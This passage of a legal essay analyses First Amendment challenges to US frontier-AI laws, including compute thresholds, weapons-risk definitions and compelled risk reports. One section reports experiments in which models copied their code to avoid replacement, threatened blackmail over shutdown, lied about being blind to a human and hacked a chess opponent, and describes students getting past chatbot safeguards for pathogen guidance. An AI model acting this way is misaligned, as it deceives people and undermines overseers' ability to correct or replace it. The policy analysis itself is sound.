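A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, would base coverage on the company instead of the model, for example on the company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power. Coverage would then depend even less on what a model outputs, but the comparison with *Minneapolis Star* would be more direct, because the law would single out companies by size alone.

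### An American copy of the EU test

Suppose Congress copied the EU's test for systemic risk, including the criteria in Annex XIII. Some of those criteria depend on content much more than others.

| Kind of criterion | Examples | Does it refer to content? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Parameters, amount of training data, training compute | No, but judging the "quality" of the data might |
| Reach | Number of business users and registered end users | No |
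| General performance | Benchmark scores compared with the most advanced models, autonomy, ability to learn new tasks | An evaluator must examine answers, but no subject has to count more than another |
| Domain knowledge | A benchmark on virology or weapons, if officials choose one | Yes, because the test names a subject |

A model American statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball instead uses a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. This is as neutral as a compute threshold, but it increases a company's duties as its audience grows, so a developer could again cite *Minneapolis Star*.

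General performance is the difficult category. A broad test covers mathematics, law, medicine and much else, so it doesn't single out one subject, and *City of Austin* allows officials to read speech in order to classify it. But the score depends on whether the answers are right. If a law put extra duties on the three most accurate encyclopedias, their publishers could reasonably say that the state was burdening them because of what their articles say, even though the law favored no topic. A state regulating AI would reply that it is measuring a machine's skill, as it might measure a car's top speed. The choice of questions matters too, because a court could see a supposedly general benchmark as a subject-matter test if half its questions were about pathogens.

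The EU's central phrase, capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, does not refer to any particular subject matter. In that one respect, it would be easier to defend in an American court than a clause about models that can help build weapons, although the weapons clause describes the danger much more accurately.

### Official discretion and vagueness

The EU test would also be weaker because it gives officials more discretion. The European Commission can designate a model after considering seven criteria with no set weights, and American courts distrust that much official discretion over speech, even if no one has abused it. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide who could place newspaper racks on public property, on any terms the mayor thought "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court let a newspaper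 challenge the rule without first applying for a permit. A publisher that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage of the mayor, which would be hard to prove.

*Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992) involved a Georgia county that charged up to $1,000 a day for a demonstration permit. An official could adjust the fee to reflect the expected cost of keeping order. He asked for $100 from a group opposed to the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because no standards limited the official's choice. It also held that the fee depended on content, since the official had to estimate how angrily people would react to the message.

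An American official with the Commission's power could designate a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the president and spare a rival with the same scores. Companies already worry about this. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, a critique of a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, that the company "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch".

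*Lakewood* applies only to rules closely connected to expression. The Court said that an ordinary building permit would rarely raise the same concern, even when a newspaper needs the building. A designation that leads only to safety reports also differs from a permit to publish. A law that required licenses for models would be more open to a *Lakewood* challenge. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reviews an earlier model bill that sorted AI systems into tiers by their capabilities and had officials grant permits through "a holistic judgment based on a set of rubrics". That bill would have combined a capability trigger with broad discretion over who could proceed.

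Under the related doctrine of vagueness, a law must tell people in advance what it covers, and courts apply this requirement more strictly when speech is at stake. A company starting a six-month training run can calculate how much compute it will use, but it can't know whether its model will match the most advanced ones, because that depends on what its rivals release in the meantime. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act says that people may understand a model's capabilities better once it is on the market. The EU's compute presumption reduces the problem by giving companies a number to plan around, but the law could still cover a model below that number if it turns out to be unusually capable.

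### SB 1047 as a middle case

The early version of California's SB 1047 combined compute with general performance. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its clause on similar performance compared a smaller model with what a model trained with 10^26 operations could have done in 2024.

This fixed the standard at a particular year, so a developer didn't have to guess what its rivals would release. It also didn't single out any subject as dangerous. But in early 2024 no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare its model with a hypothetical one, and officials could have disagreed with its estimate.

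The bill's exemption for developers that could rule out a hazardous capability depended more directly on content. A company could qualify if its model contained little information about pathogens, but might not if it contained a great deal. A court could reasonably find the coverage clause content-neutral and the exemption content-based.

### Why compute is a weakening measure of danger

Compute thresholds become less reliable as developers find ways to get the same performance from less training compute, and this will tempt legislators to use capability tests despite the legal risk. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2025 could be matched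 with about 10^25 by the spring of 2027. The newer model would be just as dangerous but fall far below the American threshold.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. R1's base model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, only a thirtieth of the American threshold. DeepSeek then distilled R1's abilities into much smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own answers and reasoning. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

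SB 53 doesn't say whether the compute used to train a larger model counts toward the total for a smaller model distilled from it (trained on its outputs). A company that distills its own frontier model remains a frontier developer because of the larger model. But if an outsider distills the model, perhaps by collecting answers from a public chatbot, the law may not cover the smaller model's developer. Compute used to run a model doesn't count, although models often solve harder problems when they can reason for longer.

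Anthropic (2026) acknowledges the problem in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. It proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, and says that as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls, "it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". At the rate above, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for a little over two years of progress. The lower threshold would also cover many harmless models, so a state would probably still need a revenue or spending test to keep the law manageable.

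A state would also find it harder to satisfy intermediate scrutiny as dangerous models fall below the compute threshold and ordinary ones rise above it. A capability test would fit the danger better, but developers would have a stronger argument that it is content-based.

### What the federal proposals use

Congress has mostly kept to thresholds based on compute and money. The leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations as the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among its six sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction and referral to two committees on July 23. If enacted, the bill would block state rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section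 Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

The bill adds two higher tiers, measured over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. An earlier draft used revenue alone, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticized it because a lab with plenty of capital and no revenue would have no duties. The new version gives such a lab the basic duties. But the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab that has spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing still does not have to publish a safety framework.

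A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Under the bill, the official must target models and developers that present catastrophic risk, while taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Such improvements can justify lowering a compute threshold, which the official can't do. The instruction to target catastrophic risk also helps a developer argue that the threshold is a proxy for danger. The official could in theory use this discretion to favor a company by raising a spending threshold to just above what it spends, but only after public notice and comment, and the change would take at least 180 days to come into effect.

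Blocking a model would depend on the risk of harm, and it would give officials more power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, which could come first, would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

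If models are speech, these orders would look like prior restraints, which stop speech before a court has ruled on it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case there. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government but leaves the developer to start the proceedings.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is closer to *Freedman*. It would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But Hashim reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. The department also couldn't set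 standards for what counts as a safe model. Hashim considers these provisions far too weak, and as safety policy they may be, but they would leave officials little room to punish a company for what its models say.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because of the spending test, it would cover the well-funded lab with no sales that escapes the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers.

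Other federal bills use similar coverage tests or refer to capability in the duties they impose. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal set a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Secretary of Energy could propose changes to the threshold, but only Congress could approve them. That leaves almost no room for official favoritism, although Congress may not act as fast as training methods improve. A June 2026 House bill would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

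Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined further legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, one of Amodei's proposals is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The wait would depend on what a company does with its model, regardless of what the model can tell the public about weapons. Congress would still have to define which new models must wait. If it chose models much stronger than their predecessors, it would need a test of general performance, and the company could dispute the choice of benchmark.

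## Do harm-based definitions turn a safety law into a speech law?

Once a developer passes the compute threshold, its heaviest duties in California and New York depend on catastrophic risk. Both states define this risk partly by thresholds for deaths and property damage, which have nothing to do with speech. But the definition also requires the model to be involved in the harm in one of three ways. One of these is providing expert-level help with a weapon, which can consist entirely of explaining something to a person.

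### How each kind of harm comes about

The prong on unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes mostly covers a system's actions. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its ventilators, patients can die even if nobody reads anything the agent writes. The prong on evading control is similar. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its code into the computer meant for its successor. In another experiment, models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program.

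Conduct under these two prongs can also involve words. The committee described a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire someone online to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites, and claimed to be a human with impaired vision. In a test of Anthropic's Claude 4, researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. Lies and threats like these work only if someone understands them. But the second prong covers them only when they would be a crime, such as extortion or theft, if a human committed them, and the First Amendment gives such speech little protection. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court again listed fraud among the few traditional categories in which a law based on content doesn't automatically face strict scrutiny.

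The weapons prong is harder to classify because a model can help in several ways. The committee's biological example mostly involves explanation. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students got past chatbots' safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots explained how to make and spread the pathogens and how to find DNA companies that might not screen orders.

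In the committee's chemical example, from 2022, researchers changed an AI system for inventing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it had designed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 53 wouldn't cover such a specialized system, but a general-purpose model might produce a similar list. An AI agent could also do some of the work itself, such as ordering DNA and operating laboratory equipment over the internet.

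A developer would choose to challenge the law's treatment of help that takes the form of explanation. It might also quote the committee's long passage on chatbots that spread propaganda and sway voters as evidence that legislators wanted to control opinion, but that evidence is weak because the drafters left persuasion out of the definition.

### Code that acts and code that informs

California's best authority is *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, which film studios encrypt to prevent copying. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program with an article about it because he thought readers would want to see the evidence. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 federal law against distributing tools designed mainly to get around digital locks.

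The court agreed with Corley that computer code can be speech. A recipe is speech even though following it requires an oven, and a program can teach something to a programmer who reads it. But the court rejected his claim that code deserves the same protection as a recipe or a blueprint. Those have no effect until a person understands them, decides to use them and acts, while a program can take effect after a single click. Congress had restricted DeCSS because of what it made a computer do, regardless of what it might teach a reader. The court therefore treated the restriction as content-neutral, like a ban on skeleton keys with slogans on them. It upheld the restriction under intermediate scrutiny, even though the government could have chosen to punish only people who used the program illegally.

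*Corley* fits the prongs on cyberattacks and loss of control very well. An AI agent that breaks into a bank is much like a skeleton key, and a state can object to the break-in regardless of what the agent's code would teach a programmer. But the same reasoning weakens the state's case when a chatbot explains how to keep a nerve agent stable, because the explanation, like a recipe, does nothing until someone understands it and acts on it.

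The state could respond that it is regulating the model's weights rather than its answers, and that a rule about weights concerns a machine's function because a computer runs them and nobody reads them. But a chatbot's function is to produce text for people. A state worried about weapons cares which text a model produces, whereas Congress didn't care which films DeCSS unlocked.

Paradis offers developers another argument against applying *Corley* to them. He distinguishes the steps a computer carries out from the data those steps work on, and argues that a language model's weights are data made from speech. But DeCSS also depended on data, secret keys taken from a licensed DVD player, so the distinction is less clear than it sounds. Part of his argument also helps the state. He reports that appeals courts have applied intermediate scrutiny to laws against distributing instructions for evading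 taxes, making illegal drugs or committing murder for hire, but notes that the Supreme Court has never squarely adopted that approach. If courts keep applying it, a recipe for a nerve agent would get less protection than *Corley* implies.

### The encryption cases and the gun files

Developers often cite two cases about encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. In the 1990s, federal export rules required a license to post encryption software online where foreigners could get it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method he had developed as a doctoral student at Berkeley. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expressive. It rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes constitutional protection, noting that computers would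 soon respond to spoken commands. It did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, has the same protection.

Bernstein had also translated his program into English, line by line. The court thought the English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than the code. This part of the opinion would help an AI developer most, because a chatbot's answer about a pathogen is also in English.

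But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then changed its rules, and the court dismissed the appeal in April 2000 without a rehearing.

The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law but helps developers less. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website and challenged the export rules that restricted this. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

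Model weights resemble object code more than source code, and the newest appellate ruling is less favorable to code that people don't read. New Jersey made it a crime to give files for 3D-printing a gun to anyone who isn't a licensed manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The company Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit in February (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, 2026). The court held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use", as quoted by the gun-rights site Bearing Arms (2026).

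The company lost because its complaint didn't include enough facts to show that its files were expressive, as Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explains. An AI developer could include more facts in its complaint. If it publishes its weights, for example, it could point to researchers who study them and write about what they find. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have trouble showing that they communicate anything, so it would have to rely on the model's answers.

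In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment protects code that communicates something, without further signs of expressiveness. It said the appeals courts now disagree on this question. For now, *Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, but neither *Corley* nor the New Jersey decision binds those in California.

The gun files also resemble the middle kind of weapons help. If a model writes a DNA sequence that a laboratory machine can turn directly into part of a virus, the person using it may need to understand very little. A state could treat that file like DeCSS or the files for a printable gun, but it would have a much harder time treating a conversation about laboratory technique that way.

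### When expert advice supports terrorism

A developer's best authority on the weapons prong is the Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a group the Secretary of State has designated a foreign terrorist organization. When the Court ruled, the maximum sentence was 15 years in prison, or life if someone died as a result. Support includes money, weapons, training in a "specific skill", and expert advice based on "specialized knowledge".

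Two Americans and six organizations wanted to help two designated groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, with peaceful activities. They planned to teach PKK members to use international law to settle disputes and to petition the United Nations. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and deserved only intermediate scrutiny. The Court disagreed, because whether the plaintiffs could speak to these groups depended "on what they say". The law banned advice on petitioning the United Nations but allowed them to share general knowledge.

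SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" is very close to "expert advice or assistance" in the terrorism law at issue in *Humanitarian Law Project*. The Court found that law content-based as applied to the plaintiffs, even though it covered specialized advice on any subject. SB 53 is more exposed in this respect because its weapons prong names the subject. A court that follows the decision would therefore probably treat that prong as content-based when the alleged assistance is an explanation. California could reply that the terrorism law made the communication itself a crime, while SB 53 covers assistance only as part of a risk of mass death or enormous damage. That difference bears more on how heavily the law burdens speech than on whether it refers to content.

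The Court nevertheless upheld the terrorism law by six votes to three. Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism was an interest of the highest order, but the justices disagreed over whether peaceful advice could help terrorists. The majority concluded that it could, because a group might negotiate to buy time before its next attack, or spend money raised for relief on weapons. American help could also make the group look more legitimate and anger allies such as Turkey, which was fighting the PKK. The majority did not require proof that these lessons would lead to violence, since a law meant to prevent attacks must often rest on "informed judgment". Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought the government had not made the strong showing needed to prosecute people for teaching lawful methods of political change.

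The link between expertise and violence is much more direct under SB 53 than it was in the Supreme Court case. Instructions for stabilizing a nerve agent help an attacker more obviously than a class on the United Nations does. The ruling also gives states some help defending the vague term "expert-level". The plaintiffs had complained that nobody could tell "specific" skills from "general" knowledge, and asked whether a geography lesson would count as training. The Court refused to consider hypothetical borderline cases because the plaintiffs' own plans clearly qualified. A developer whose model walks users through making a nerve agent would be unable to rely on such cases for the same reason.

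But the Court's reasons for upholding the law do not easily apply to chatbots. The law covered only speech to designated foreign groups, under their direction, or in coordination with them, and the speaker had to know who they were. The plaintiffs could still write whatever they liked about the PKK on their own. The Court warned that it was not approving limits on independent speech, even speech that helps terrorists, or a similar ban on support for domestic groups. A chatbot that answers the public is more like an author whose book anyone can buy than a consultant to the PKK. The majority also deferred to Congress and the State Department on national security and foreign relations, where a state legislature can claim less expertise.

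### Comparing a model's answer with what is already public

SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, but the exclusion applies mostly to the weapons part of the definition. If an AI agent breaks into a power company using a published technique, the risk still counts under the law, because the danger comes from the break-in.

If an evaluator gets 30 alarming answers from a model and finds 26 of them in much the same form in textbooks and journals, only the other four can contribute to a catastrophic risk under California's law. This exclusion makes the law much narrower and answers the complaint that California is treating a chatbot as dangerous for repeating what any library contains. The terrorism law has no such limit. It barred the plaintiffs from teaching the PKK about international law, even though anyone can study the subject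 in a library.

The exclusion puts the state at a disadvantage because the evaluator must compare the model's words with other people's words to decide whether the risk counts. A developer can also quote the exclusion against the state. By exempting some "information that a frontier model outputs", the legislature seems to accept that the definition covers other information a model outputs.

Comparing texts does not by itself make a law content-based in the sense that triggers strict scrutiny. Juries in copyright cases routinely compare novels and songs, and *City of Austin* allows officials to read speech to classify it. The weapons prong sets the subject, and the exclusion then removes answers that are not new. The reference to weapons is the greater constitutional problem, and deleting the exclusion would broaden the law without solving that problem.

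The old encryption rules drew such a line more crudely, based on the medium. Junger could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a license, but he would have needed one to export an electronic copy if the code was of a controlled type. Under SB 53, publication in any accessible form can exempt a model's answer, so a developer can't complain that the state permits the text on paper but counts it against a chatbot.

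The exclusion is harder to apply when the danger comes from putting public facts together. In 1979, the federal government persuaded a Wisconsin judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on unclassified sources, but the government argued that the assembled explanation was dangerous. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The model that combines forty papers into one procedure raises the same issue. "Substantially similar form" could mean only that each fact must be public, or that someone must already have published the whole procedure. The second reading covers more of the dangerous answers, but it also makes the definition depend more on how a model arranges lawful information.

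A developer's assessment can also change because of what other people publish. If a virologist publishes a missing step in March, a risk that the developer reported in February may no longer count, even though the model is the same and the danger may have grown. And when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the law doesn't settle whether the forum or the foundation model that wrote the answer counts as the public source.

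### Reporting a risk and barring a release

A definition has no effect until another clause uses it. SB 53 uses its definition mainly to require assessments and reports, and a developer can release a model that gives expert-level help with weapons if the developer's own framework allows it. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* risked prison for speaking. SB 53 mainly requires developers to speak about their models, which raises the question of whether the state may compel that speech.

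SB 53 also restricts speech directly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban applies to statements on one subject, so a developer could call it content-based. But the state has wide power to stop companies from misleading customers, and the good-faith exception protects a company whose good-faith statement turns out to be wrong.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act went much further, using its definition of critical harm to bar the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban would have resembled the restriction on DeCSS when the risk came from an AI agent committing crimes by itself. When the risk came from what a model could explain about weapons, the ban was closer to the Vermont law in *Sorrell* than any clause now in force in California or New York is. It could have kept a model's answers from users who wanted to read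 them, much as Vermont kept prescribing records from companies that wanted to use them. Both measures also applied only to certain companies.

Unlike the other law, New York's wasn't meant to stop anyone from being persuaded. Its bar covered even the developer's own staff in ordinary use, so it also didn't leave a model available to people who favored one side of a debate. A developer could probably show that New York restricted information because of its content, but not that it discriminated by viewpoint.

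In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended a similar restriction in SB 1047. They imagined a rule under which safety experts try to make a model design a new biological weapon. If the experts succeed and the developer can't stop users from doing the same, it must keep the model off the market until safety methods improve. They think this would be constitutional, mainly because they don't regard a model's output as human expression. They would object if California rejected developers' safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. New York's restriction had a milder version of the second problem, because a cautious developer unsure what counted as an unreasonable risk might have held back a model that a court would have let it release.

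How much speech the bar would have suppressed depends on how the developer releases its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can filter answers about weapons. If the filters reduce the risk enough, the bar doesn't apply, and users lose only a few answers. A company that publishes the model's weights can't filter answers reliably, because anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. Lawfare accepts that SB 1047 would have restricted some open releases for this reason. A developer could argue that withholding an entire model from the public to suppress a few dangerous answers burdens far more speech than necessary. The state would answer, as the government did successfully in *Corley*, that nobody can recall a file once it has spread worldwide.

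Under the bar, the developer would have made its own judgment and could have released the model without asking an official, at the risk of a later lawsuit. It was therefore not a licensing system like the one in *Bernstein*. That would have taken away the developer's strongest procedural argument, but an injunction against release would still have had to overcome the courts' suspicion of orders that stop speech in advance. The Ninth Circuit noted that the national security exception for such orders requires proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A failed laboratory test alone may not meet that standard.

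Salib and his coauthors also argue that help with mass-casualty weapons would almost certainly count as speech integral to a crime or as material assistance to foreign terrorists, both of which the government can restrict. For the second category, they read too much into *Humanitarian Law Project*, because the Supreme Court didn't place the plaintiffs' advice outside the First Amendment. The government had compared such advice to the words of a conspiracy, but the Court declined in a footnote to consider the comparison because the government hadn't developed it.

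The exception for speech integral to a crime usually depends on a particular crime or a speaker's criminal purpose. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer deciding whether to release a model has no such intent, and most of the model's users will never ask about weapons. The exception might cover an answer given to a known terrorist, but it probably wouldn't justify holding back the whole model.

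### Two ways to redraft the weapons prong

A legislature could rewrite the prong to cover only what a model does. A hypothetical version might read: "carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a step in the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon." Evaluators could test for this by giving an agent access to a simulated laboratory and seeing whether it orders materials and runs the equipment. The clause would fit *Corley* much better, because the harm would no longer depend on a person understanding an explanation. The exclusion for public information would also become largely unnecessary, so nobody would have to search the scientific literature for similar text.

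But this version would leave out much of the danger that led legislators to include weapons. It would exclude the chatbots in the MIT exercise, which only gave advice, and a model that coached a terrorist through every step of making a nerve agent while the terrorist did the physical work. It might even exclude an agent that could run the whole laboratory, if a human accomplice closely supervised it.

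The other approach keeps expert advice in the definition but limits it by the user's purpose: "giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, in response to a request that shows an intent to injure people." This would bring the clause closer to *Humanitarian Law Project*, where the speakers knew they were dealing with terrorist groups, and to the exception for speech integral to a crime. The definition would still refer to content, so a developer could ask for strict scrutiny, but the state would have a stronger defense. A student writing about arms control could ask detailed questions without the answers counting toward a catastrophic risk.

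An evaluator could test this version before release by posing as an attacker and stating a plan to kill people. Real attackers are unlikely to be so open. A model that refused everyone who mentioned murder would pass the test, even if it gave the same instructions to a terrorist who claimed to be a student.

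## Are duties to assess and report dangerous capabilities compelled speech?

SB 53 mostly requires developers to report on their models, so a challenger's main objection would be to what the state makes developers say. The Supreme Court has recognized a right not to speak since *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), when it held that schools could not force Jehovah's Witness children to salute the flag. But governments routinely require businesses to disclose information on food labels, in accident reports and in filings for investors, and judges rarely object. In a series of recent cases, most of them against California, courts have tried to distinguish unconstitutional compelled speech from permissible disclosure requirements.

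### Clinic notices and content-moderation reports

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against two notices that California required from pregnancy clinics that oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number to call. Unlicensed clinics had to say that they had no license and no licensed medical provider.

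The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed clinics' notice because it described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. The unlicensed clinics' notice was true and concerned their own services, but the Court found it too burdensome even under *Zauderer*. A clinic with a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages, and California had shown only a hypothetical harm. The majority said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". A report on a model's dangers concerns the developer's own product, which helps the state defend the requirement, but AI risk reports are too new to have been "long considered permissible".

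In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California, applied *NIFLA* to a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on their content moderation. The reports had to cover categories including hate speech, extremism, misinformation and foreign political interference, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for the unanimous panel that blocked those reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

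California had called its law a transparency measure, and the court asked, "transparency into what?" A company can't explain how it defines extremism without revealing what it thinks extremism is. In a passage that AEI quotes, the court objected that the company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State". The court suggested that California could have asked for less, such as a sample of removed posts without the company's reasons for removing them.

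The same law also required companies to publish their terms of service, and that requirement stayed in force because X did not appeal it. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, thinks this requirement has serious constitutional defects too. But requiring a company to post its existing policy is much easier to defend than requiring it to explain that policy in the state's vocabulary.

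### Confidential risk reports about children

The same three judges heard a second California case that day, which is closer to SB 53 because it concerned risk assessments. The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required companies to write a report before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. Companies had to assess in the report whether the service could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risks they found. The Attorney General could ask for the report, but the public would not see it.

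Judge Smith (2024), writing for the panel in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, held that the assessment duty probably violated the First Amendment on its face. The panel lifted the trial court's block on the rest of the Act. According to EFF, a digital rights group, it did so because the trial court had not applied the right tests to those provisions.

A challenger to SB 53 would use two points from the opinion. First, California had argued that the reports were confidential, but the Ninth Circuit said the First Amendment still applied to them. It relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. Second, the court thought California was censoring indirectly by "delegating the controversial question" of what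 might harm children to the companies, according to AEI. A company that must state in writing that its service might show children something harmful, and then plan to prevent it, will probably remove the material.

But the court also said that making businesses measure and disclose some kinds of risk might not be a problem. It objected because the risk at issue was children's exposure to speech that the state disfavored. A report on whether an AI agent can break into a power company has nothing to do with exposure to speech, but a report on whether a chatbot can explain how to spread a pathogen does, although California's fear is the attack that might follow.

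### Training data

California also requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Musk's company xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compels speech. On March 4, 2026, a federal trial judge refused to block the law, and thought it important that it did not require xAI to give its opinions about the data.

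xAI appealed. California has told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That is the language of intermediate scrutiny. The court heard argument on November 18, and its decision could be the first from a federal appeals court on what a state may make an AI developer disclose.

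A win for California would settle only part of the argument over SB 53. Which books a company used to train a model is a fact about the past, even if the company wants to keep it secret, but SB 53 also requires companies to assess what the finished model might do.

### The climate ruling

The most important precedent for that question is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on November 9, 2026. The case concerned two climate laws that California enacted in 2023. SB 253, which Wiener also wrote, requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million, the same threshold as in SB 53, to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute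 Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Several business groups sued, arguing that the laws compelled companies "to speak the State's preferred views on climate change", according to Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. The trial judge treated both laws as regulating commercial speech and declined to block either. The Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered the appeal. At the January hearing, the judges focused on the line between standardized data and a "judgment-driven narrative", according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026).

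SB 253 sorts emissions into three groups. For a company that makes trucks, Scope 1 is what comes out of its own factory, and Scope 2 comes from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else along the chain, such as emissions from the steel mill that supplied the metal and exhaust from the trucks once customers are driving them.

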